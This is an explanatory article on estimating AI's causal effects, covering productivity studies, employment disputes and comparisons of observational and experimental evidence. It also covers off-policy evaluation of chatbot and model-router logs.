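Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such a rollout to study an AI assistant that suggested responses to customer-support agents. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they found that access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled agents. The estimate would be too high if managers had started with teams that were about to improve anyway. Effects also varied between agents in a field experiment at Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that response times fell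 by about 12% for one fifth of the agents and rose by about 9% for another fifth.

Staggered adoption can mislead researchers in a way that economists have recognised only fairly recently. Suppose AI adds 10 units to a team's monthly output in its first month of use and 30 in its second, and nothing else changes. An early team gets AI at the start of month 2 and a late team at the start of month 3.

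| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late team | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The traditional regression has an intercept for each team, an intercept for each month and one coefficient for having AI. Here that coefficient is the average of two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains 10 and the late team gains nothing, so the first comparison correctly gives 10. Between months 2 and 3, the late team adopts AI and gains 10. The early team, now the comparison group, gains 20 because its benefit from AI is still growing. The second comparison therefore gives −10, and the regression estimate is zero, even though AI raised output in every month it was used.

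Newer estimators avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not adopted yet. In the example, they would recover the early team's first gain of 10 but not its later gain of 30, because by month 3 everyone has AI and there is no one left to compare the team with.

### More code, and then what?

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used these methods at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for others to check. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months of the study, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

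That before-and-after comparison also captures the effects of everything else that happened at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change on adopting AI with changes among coworkers. A simple regression put the average effect of adoption at 42%. Adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month reduced the estimate to 22%. Two estimators that use only people who have not yet adopted AI as the comparison group gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

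In the two-team example, the traditional regression was too low, but here the newer estimators gave lower figures. He and colleagues explain that output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and that these estimators treat the rise as a company-wide trend rather than an effect of AI. They think this understates an effect that grows with use. Their preferred model lets the effect grow with accumulated use and estimates a 46% gain by April 2026. But productive developers also accumulate use faster, so He and colleagues are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size.

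The comparison group also included some AI users. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two AI tools the company tracked, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled AI-written. Counting these 36 as adopters raised the simple estimate from 42% to 51%.

Developers can easily inflate a count that managers have made a target, for instance by splitting work into smaller pieces. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company hit its target partly by having software check the code, which a study of pull requests alone would not have shown.

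In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of them.

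The estimated effect of AI on programmers' output ranges from a nearly threefold increase to nothing detectable, depending on the outcome measured. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review and launch what AI writes. Their method may also explain some of the difference. They divide each developer's output by that developer's earlier average, so they can study releases only among people who had already released something. For GitHub's autonomous agent, that left 7,335 adopters, compared with 57,377 in the analysis of commits.

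Averaging developers' percentage gains also gives a different answer from measuring total growth. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but total commits rise by only 11%. The marketplace figures lack a comparison group. Use of new apps might have fallen even without AI, or users might need more than three months to find a good one.

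Both studies must account for developers choosing when to adopt. Someone may sign up for a coding agent because a big project is about to start, and the project then raises output whether or not the agent helps. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who was similarly active in the same week of the previous year. This reduces the risk that the comparison group includes undetected users of the same AI tools, but it assumes the two years are otherwise alike. As a check, they applied the method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which makes it less likely that signing up for any new tool simply coincides with the start of a busy period.

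### Italy switches off ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks, removing access for everyone in the country at once, regardless of what they were working on. Researchers could then compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, before and after the ban began.

Studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban disagree about its effect on productivity. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the ban immediately reduced the productivity of users in Italy by 8.7%. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that for one group of GitHub users, the chance of any output-related activity was about 10% higher in the first two business days of the ban. They cite earlier experimental evidence that using ChatGPT for tasks beyond its abilities makes people slower, so losing it could help some users. The two papers also measure output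 differently, and whether a user was active at all on a given day is a crude measure of work.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italian search activity with an estimate, based on other countries' data, of what it would have been without the ban. Searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three, as one would expect if people quickly found a way back in.

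People who got around the ban pull the estimate towards zero, as non-compliance does in a trial. If, for illustration, 40% of the programmers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those evaded the ban, only 30% lost access. An average fall of 8.7% would then mean a fall of 29% among those who lost access, assuming that the ban affected programmers only by removing their access to ChatGPT. No one knows the real shares, because the search data cover whole countries and do not show which programmers used a VPN.

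Studying more programmers would not make the Italian comparison much more reliable, because anything else that affected Italian programmers that week would also affect the estimate. The disruption from suddenly losing a tool may also differ from the benefit of having it for years. Someone who relies on ChatGPT could lose more in the first week than they gained when they started using it, or return to old habits within days.

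### The dispute over young workers' jobs

The effect of AI on employment is harder to study because no country has banned AI for long and all occupations are part of the same economy. Researchers mostly compare jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks with jobs in which it could do few.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by a measure of how much a language model could help with their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).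 The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would have affected all ages equally.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these figures as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. To read them causally, we would have to assume that young people's employment in exposed and less exposed jobs would have moved in parallel without AI, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

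Rising interest rates are one rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, as Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), among others, point out in *Looking for the Ladder*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In their August update, young workers' employment fell by 17.9 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. This weakens the interest-rate explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected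 software firms.

A general hiring slump could also hit young people in exposed jobs hardest, because these jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers are looking for a first job at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens this explanation. But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 17.9 points to 9.1. It isn't clear which figure is better. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education or the market for graduates, education is a confounder and the adjustment is right, but if AI is good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The most and least exposed jobs also overlap little in their share of graduates, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%.

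Earlier trends were not parallel either. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) documented a decline that began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. In the payroll data, exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 came later and took exposed jobs well below their position before the pandemic. The end of the boom cannot easily explain a decline that continued for more than three years, although something else that particularly affects young office workers, such as remote work, could. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened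 the link with AI. In the payroll data, accounting for the same measure of remote work reduced the gap only to 15.2 points.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The confidence interval for the survey's estimate included zero. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration, and changes in how the survey weighted its respondents may explain some of it.

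### Adopting firms in Denmark

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job but don't measure whether an employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, collected data on actual adoption by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

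Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement. They had also earned more before chatbots arrived, so the gap alone does not show that chatbots raised earnings. Difference-in-differences removed the gap, and the estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

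As in the United States, early-career employment fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark. Early-career workers' share of these jobs dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data ruled out a resulting drop of more than about 0.33 points in the early-career share at those workplaces. Adoption could therefore explain at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the decline.

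Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adopting firms did not drive the decline. AI may still have contributed, because a manager who expects it to do junior staff's work next year may stop hiring them now, before buying any tools. If adopters and non-adopters both do this equally, comparing them will show no effect. Comparing occupations would detect such a hiring freeze, but it would also pick up any other shock to office work, which comparing firms is better at excluding. The firm comparison estimates what happens to a firm that adopts AI, whereas the occupation comparison estimates what has happened to jobs that AI can do.

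Economists use the term "missing intercept" for an effect shared by adopters and non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it is small. In their market model, adopters can harm other firms' workers only if the adopters' own employment or wages change, and neither changed. Pay and hours in the 11 occupations also stayed at about 20% of the national total, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. These are good arguments about pay and competition between firms, but they are weaker against hiring freezes by firms that have yet to adopt, since a survey of employees leaves out people nobody hired. Humlum and Vestergaard name such freezes as a possible cause of the decline.

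The comparison was also between more and less AI use, because 41% of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had still used chatbots. The data end in 2024, before firms widely used agents that can complete long tasks. Later evidence from Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025, is also inconclusive. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that used three methods and found a slight tendency in the same direction as in the United States, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

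### Why counting "AI layoffs" doesn't work

The number of layoffs AI caused is the number that happened minus the number that would have happened without AI. Adding up the layoffs that companies say they made because of AI doesn't measure this difference, because companies report only their stated reasons for the layoffs that happened.

Suppose a firm with falling sales cuts 100 jobs and cites AI. If it would have cut 70 anyway, AI caused 30 of the layoffs, and a count based on the firm's statement is 70 too high. Some executives have a motive to blame AI, since investing in AI sounds better to shareholders than losing customers. Others have a motive not to mention it, because blaming AI may anger staff and the public. Even an honest executive would have to guess how many people the firm would have kept without AI.

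The count also misses layoffs at firms that lose business to competitors using AI. A translation agency that loses its clients this way will probably blame weak demand when it dismisses its translators. AI may also prevent layoffs by helping a firm grow, but firms don't announce the layoffs they avoid.

Layoffs may be the wrong measure of AI's effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap in the US payroll data came from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in those least exposed. A firm that used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires none because of AI would add nothing to a count of AI layoffs.

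## How well observational estimates match experiments

Researchers who study adoption without randomisation usually can't check their estimates. They occasionally can, when an organisation has randomised a treatment for some people while others chose it for themselves. Researchers then estimate the same effect from the people who weren't randomised, using the usual adjustments, and compare the result with the trial's estimate.

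In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared observational estimates with the results of a randomised trial of a US job-training scheme. In the trial, training raised men's annual earnings by $886. When he replaced the trial's control group with men from national surveys, the standard adjustments of the time often gave large negative effects. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba came close to the trial's result by comparing trainees only with similar men, in a subsample with longer earnings records. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with modern methods. Once they restricted the data to comparable people, most methods produced similar estimates, but these did not always match the trial's. The methods also failed a placebo test, producing estimates that training had lowered earnings in 1975, before it began.

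Observational estimates match experiments better in some fields than in others. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites medical reviews that found good agreement between observational studies and trials, and advertising research in which common observational methods often failed to measure the true effect. Neither finding applies closely to software, where users often decide whether to switch on a feature.

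### A Windows feature released in two ways

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, compared observational and experimental evidence on a new Windows feature, using data from two weeks in December 2022. Microsoft had offered the feature for some months, but users had to switch it on in the settings. In an observational sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% had it on. Microsoft also ran a trial on 435,170 devices whose owners had not opted in, turning the feature on for a random 2.6% and making it unavailable to the rest.

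Microsoft hid the feature's identity so that it could release the data, and outsiders don't know whether the feature involves AI. The study is therefore evidence about software rollouts, and results for a chatbot or coding assistant could differ.

People who opted in used their devices for about 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. Heavy use can also affect how a device performs, which makes it a confounder. Young and Dillon adjusted for it, along with browser use, past habits, region, manufacturer and technical specifications.

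One of their two outcomes was a general measure of performance that the feature was not designed to change. They first estimated each device's probability of having the feature. They then dropped the 32% of the observational sample with a probability below 2.6% or above 97.4%, because those devices had too few counterparts for comparison. They tried several adjustment methods and preferred a doubly robust estimator, which models both the outcome and which devices had the feature. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this estimator gives the right answer in large samples as long as at least one of the two models is correct.

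| Effect on general performance | Raw difference, all devices | Raw difference, comparable devices | Adjusted, comparable devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selected users | 1.208 | 0.552 | 0.206 |
| Trial | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.210 |

The adjusted estimates are almost identical, but both are imprecise. Their standard errors are 0.056 and 0.077, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.18. The data are therefore compatible with a bias nearly as large as the effect.

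The benchmark also depends on adjustment. The trial's unadjusted figure for comparable devices was 0.309. In the trial, 49.5% of the devices that got the feature had highly engaged users, compared with 44.9% of the rest. About 11,500 devices got the feature, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than one percentage point. Young and Dillon judge the groups balanced by a common rule of thumb, but something besides the random draw may have influenced which devices got the feature. If so, both estimates rely on the same adjustment, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the adjustment worked.

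The results also depended on how carefully Young and Dillon fitted their models. Machine-learning methods have settings called hyperparameters, such as the depth of a decision tree, which control how closely a model follows its training data. Analysts tune them by checking predictions on data the model has not seen. When Young and Dillon skipped this step, some flexible methods were as biased as the raw comparison. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. At its default settings, its weights were very unstable, and it gave an estimate of −55 with a standard error of 84. Another tree-based method predicted almost as well at its defaults as when tuned. In general, models that predicted better gave less biased estimates, which is useful because analysts can measure predictive accuracy without a trial.

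### The outcome that adjustment could not fix

The second outcome was the one that the feature was meant to change. In the trial, the feature reduced the probability of this outcome by 43%. The best observational estimate was a fall of 54%, and none of the five methods did much better than the raw comparison. (Nearly 99% of devices without the feature had the outcome, so percentages and percentage points are almost the same here.)

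Young and Dillon suspect an unmeasured confounder. Their variables, a standard set that Microsoft uses in many analyses, barely predicted the targeted outcome among adopters. Given one adopter's device with the outcome and one without, a model using them correctly identified which was which 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two treatments may also have differed. Adopters had chosen the feature and some had probably had it for months, whereas the trial devices got it for two weeks without their owners asking. If the effect grows over time or depends on how people use the feature, each estimate could be correct for its own treatment, and measuring more confounders would not make the two agree.

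### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can't rule out an unmeasured confounder, but sensitivity analysis lets them calculate how strong one would have to be to change a conclusion.

The version that Young and Dillon used describes a hypothetical confounder U with three numbers. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U would explain, after accounting for the treatment and the measured characteristics. C_D² is how much U would sharpen predictions of who gets the treatment. The correlation ρ measures how closely U's influence on the outcome lines up with its influence on treatment. If the two are unrelated, ρ is zero and U causes no bias. In general, the bias can be no larger than

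|ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

where S is a scale factor calculated from the data.

The analyst next chooses ρ, here 0.5, and sets C_Y² and C_D² equal to each other. The robustness value is their shared value when the largest possible bias equals the whole estimate. To judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible, the analyst leaves out each measured characteristic in turn and calculates how strong it would have been as a hidden confounder.

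The robustness value for the targeted outcome was 74.8%, meaning that a hidden confounder would have to account for about three quarters of the remaining variation in both outcome and treatment to bring the estimate down to zero. The strongest measured confounder of the general outcome, total device usage, accounted for 2.3% of this variation in the outcome and 1.3% in treatment. A hidden confounder of that strength would move the targeted estimate by only about one percentage point. The estimate therefore passed the usual check easily, even though it was about 11 percentage points too large.

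The usual check tests only whether a confounder could plausibly eliminate the effect. In this case it could not, and the feature did have a large effect. Less confounding is needed to get the size of the effect wrong. The bound is proportional to C_Y × C_D, so an 11-point error needs about a fifth as much confounding as a 54-point error, or roughly 15% for both outcome and treatment. That is still far more confounding than total device usage produces, so even a check against the correct figure would probably have looked reassuring.

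The estimate for the general outcome was the one that matched the trial, yet its robustness value was only 1.31%. The effect was 0.03 standard deviations, and weak confounding can reduce an effect that small to zero. Young and Dillon recommend checking how well the measured characteristics predict the outcome, and testing the estimate against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the treatment's cost.

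### What a small trial can check

A company with a large usage log might run a small trial to check estimates from the log. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial can refute such estimates but that, without further assumptions, it cannot validate them for every kind of user.

Let τ(x) be the true effect for users with characteristics x, and ω(x) the estimate from the log, so the error is Δ(x) = τ(x) − ω(x). The company wants to confirm that this error stays within some tolerance for all x. Fawkes and colleagues show that if a test approves bad estimates at most 5% of the time, it also approves good estimates at most 5% of the time, no matter how many people are in the trial.

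The proof starts with a case in which the error is small for everyone, then adds a large error for a very narrow group, such as people who use the product for 41.30 to 41.31 hours. If the group is narrow enough, a trial of any given size will almost certainly include nobody from it. The trial data then look the same in both cases, so a test that accepts the first will also accept the second. A trial can still reveal large errors among the kinds of people it includes, so it can put a lower limit on the strength of confounding, but no useful upper limit.

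Averages are easier to check because a tiny group has little influence on them, so a large enough trial can show that the average error is small in the population it covers. But an observational estimate that matches the experiment on one outcome may not match it on another. If Microsoft had checked its adjustment only on general performance, it would have had good reason to trust the adjustment for the targeted outcome too, but that estimate would have been wrong.

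One way around the theorem is to assume that the error changes smoothly, so that similar users have similar errors. Estimators that combine data from a trial and a log rely on such assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues developed a method based on smoothness and tested it on simulated data that met its assumptions. It predicted effects better than the alternatives, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time.

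### Chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and MIT researchers have collected both trial and usage data on ChatGPT and emotional well-being, but they did not estimate the same effect from each. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

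In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But the study did not randomise time spent, which ranged from an average of 1 to 28 minutes a day across participants. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps, but it can't account for later events. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot more.

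The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this.

Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is not purely experimental, because it adjusts for time spent, which the random assignment had affected. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for people with text. Someone who spent six minutes was therefore a fairly heavy user in the text group but a typical one in the expressive-voice group, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people, who might have differed in loneliness anyway. Comparing the groups as randomised, without adjusting for time, would avoid this problem.

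A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combines the trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. In both datasets, heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence and less socialising. This agreement does not confirm the observational finding, because people in both datasets chose how much to use ChatGPT, and the same confounding could have produced both correlations. A trial could check the finding by randomising the amount of use, for instance by giving some people a daily limit, and comparing the effect with the correlation.

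### When a biased estimate is good enough

Someone deciding whether to use a treatment may not need to know exactly how large its effect is. In *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) argue that biased estimates can lead to decisions at least as good as those based on a small trial.

Suppose a treatment is worth using if its effect exceeds some threshold. Let m be the true effect minus the threshold, and b the true effect minus the average observational estimate. If the trial's estimate is unbiased and both estimates are normally distributed, the observational one leads to fewer wrong decisions when

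b / m < 1 − √γ

where γ is the variance of the observational estimate divided by that of the trial's. A bias that exaggerates a worthwhile effect makes b/m negative, so it does no harm to the decision. A bias that carries the estimate past the threshold makes b/m greater than 1, and then no amount of extra observational data will help.

In the invented router log, the large model was 12.5 points better than the small one but looked 13 points worse. With a threshold of zero, m is 12.5 and b is 25.5, so b/m is about 2 and the log leads to the wrong choice. If the log had understated the large model's advantage by only 5 points, b/m would be 0.4. The log would then be more likely than a trial to lead to the right choice if its variance was less than 36% of the trial's, which would require a log roughly three times as large as the trial.

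To decide whom to treat, it may be enough to rank people correctly by how much they would benefit. Fernández-Loría and Provost proved that confounding preserves this ranking under certain conditions. Suppose the hidden confounder is enthusiasm, and enthusiasts are both more likely to adopt an AI tool and more likely to benefit from it. For the ranking to hold, the measured characteristics that predict adoption must not predict smaller benefits. Everyone's probability of adopting the tool must also be above one half if enthusiasts would do better than others without it, and below one half if they would do worse. The proof also assumes that the confounder affects outcomes and benefits linearly.

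Early adopters of a tool may well be people who benefit more from it and would have done better anyway. If so, and since most people have not adopted the tool yet, the condition on probabilities fails and the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Researchers can look for signs that the other conditions fail, but observational data can't confirm that they hold.

Fernández-Loría and Provost tested their argument on an advertising trial with nearly 14 million users. They created confounding by removing some users according to the best predictor of website visits, then hid that predictor. This raised the raw estimate of the ads' effect to 4.08 percentage points, when the true effect was 1.03. Yet a model trained on the confounded data generally chose whom to target better than one trained on a trial of 50,000 people, except when only a small fraction of users would see the ad. Bias in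 the other direction can do much more damage. In simulations where confounding cancelled out the average effect and both models had equally large datasets, the confounded model did as well as the unconfounded one in only 1.2% of cases.

Estimates for particular kinds of people can be badly wrong even when the average is right. In one version of the job-training data, Imbens and Xu estimated an average effect close to the trial's. But their estimates for individual trainees' profiles ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, while the trial's ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817.

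In the Windows data, the observational estimates ranked the subgroups in the same order as the trial but gave different effect sizes. In the subgroup with the largest effect, the targeted outcome fell by 46 points in the trial and 56 in the observational estimates. In the subgroup with the smallest effect, it fell by 23 and 41 points, respectively. If Microsoft could offer the feature to only one of these groups, either source would lead it to the same choice. But if the feature were worth offering only where the outcome fell by more than 30 points, Microsoft would offer it to both groups based on the observational estimates and to only one based on the trial.

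## Estimating from usage logs how another system would have performed

A company that runs an AI system usually has logs of what the system did and how things turned out. Before replacing it, the company would like to know how a new version would have done on the same requests. Estimating this from the old version's logs goes by the name of off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. The old system followed the logging policy π₀(a | x), and the company is considering the target policy π(a | x). The estimand is the average outcome under the target policy:

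V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a)]

### Three estimators and one small log

Suppose a customer-support chatbot can answer a request at once or first ask a clarifying question. The old version chose at random, asking a question for 20% of vague requests and 10% of clear ones. The new version would ask one for 80% of vague requests and still 10% of clear ones. The log below is invented.

| Request and action | Logged | Solved | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Solved × weight |
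|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, asks | 200 | 140 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 560 |
| Vague, answers | 800 | 320 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80 |
| Clear, asks | 100 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 80 |
| Clear, answers | 900 | 810 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 810 |

The old chatbot solved 1,350 of the 2,000 requests, or 67.5%. To estimate the new one's success rate, the inverse-propensity estimator weights each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of the logged action, divided by the old policy's:

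V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

The weighted total is 1,530, so the estimate is 76.5%. It works because the old policy's probabilities cancel. In context x, the average of wY is

Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[Y(a) | x] = Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y(a) | x]

which is the new policy's average outcome in that context. The calculation requires no unmeasured confounding, which holds here because the old chatbot chose at random with known probabilities. It also requires overlap, but only for actions that the new policy might take.

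Large weights make the estimate noisy, since 200 logged requests represent 800. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the loss of precision. Here it is 941, less than half of the 2,000 requests in the log. If the old chatbot had asked a question on half of the vague requests, the effective sample size would have been 1,695. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the logging probabilities as a choice a company can make in advance to improve the accuracy of later estimates.

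The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each context, then averages its predictions using the new policy's probabilities:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) m(Xᵢ, a)

A model that reproduces the four success rates in the table also gives 76.5%. But a model based only on the request, not on what the chatbot did, predicts success on 46% of vague requests and 89% of clear ones. Its estimate is therefore 67.5%, as if the new policy changed nothing.

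The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds the model's errors on the logged actions, weighted as before:

V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ[Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)]

For the 200 vague requests on which the chatbot asked a question, the faulty model predicts 92 successes, but the log contains 140. Multiplying the error of 48 by its weight of 4 gives 192. The other three rows contribute −12, −9 and 9, which brings the total to 180. Dividing by 2,000 gives a correction of 9 percentage points, and adding this to 67.5% gives the right answer, 76.5%.

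The estimator also works when the model is right and the probabilities are wrong. If the analyst believes that the old chatbot asked on 40% of vague requests, inverse-propensity weighting gives 63.8%, and the new version looks worse than the old. With a correct outcome model, the errors in each row sum to zero, so wrong weights do no harm. In general, if π̂₀ is the analyst's estimate of the logging policy, the bias in context x is

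Σₐ π(a | x) × [π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x) − 1] × [E(Y(a) | x) − m(x, a)]

Each term in the bias of the doubly robust estimate multiplies an error in the probabilities by an error in the outcome model, so the bias is zero if either is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

### Training a router on partial records

The same estimates can help a developer build a new policy. Tsiourvas and colleagues used them to train routers on SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 language models. They simulated a log by keeping one model's result for each prompt and hiding the other twelve. When only accuracy counted, a router trained without correcting for how the log was produced scored 66.9 out of 100. Routers trained with various corrections scored between 83.3 and 85.0, close to the 86.0 scored by a router trained on every model's results.

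When cost was weighted heavily, one of the routers corrected for selection did worse than the uncorrected one. The simulated log was also unusually favourable to correction, because more accurate models were only somewhat more likely to answer. With accuracy between 0 and 1, the formula for choosing a model gave every model at least a 3% chance of answering each prompt. A real router often sends all similar queries to one model, so its log contains few or no answers to those queries from other models.

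### Probabilities that nobody recorded

Many systems don't log how likely they were to make each choice, so analysts have to estimate those probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) trained classifiers to predict which tool and conversational style an AI health coach would choose, given the user and the state of the conversation, and used the predicted probabilities in place of the missing ones.

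Reconstructing a system's action probabilities from its log can hide a lack of overlap. Suppose a system asks a question whenever a request contains no order number, and never otherwise, but the log omits order numbers. A classifier may estimate a 70% chance of asking for a group of requests in which the true chance was always 0 or 1. The resulting weights look harmless, even though the requests on which the system asked differ from the others in whether they contained an order number. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that users' own choice of model can confound a log in a similar way.

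### When the action is a whole answer

A router chooses among a handful of models, but a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so the old model's log rarely contains the one a new model would give. Analysts can still calculate a weight for each logged answer. For each token, the short piece of text that a model generates at each step, they divide the new model's probability by the old model's, then multiply these ratios together. Small differences accumulate quickly, so if the new model gives each token 95% of the probability that the old one did, a 200-token answer gets a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

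*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the three estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The log consisted of answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The other systems were a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a model told to be unhelpful. The outcome was a quality score from GPT-5, and a much cheaper model also scored every answer.

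Weighting the logged answers ranked only 38% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The effective sample size was under 1% of the log for the three systems that differed from the original. It was only 26% for the second run of the same model, where every weight should have been 1, so the calculated token probabilities were unreliable too. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights. This raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47% because smoothing could not add the kinds of answers that the log lacked.

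The direct method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly and the doubly robust estimator 94.1%. The direct method here used fresh answers from each system, so its success does not show that logs alone are enough. It predicted GPT-5's scores from the cheap model's scores, which works only if the relationship between the two stays the same for the new system. That relationship did not hold for the unhelpful system, and the predictions were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 expensive scores for each new system. Fresh answers also can't show how the original users would have reacted. The benchmark avoids this problem by treating GPT-5's score as the truth.

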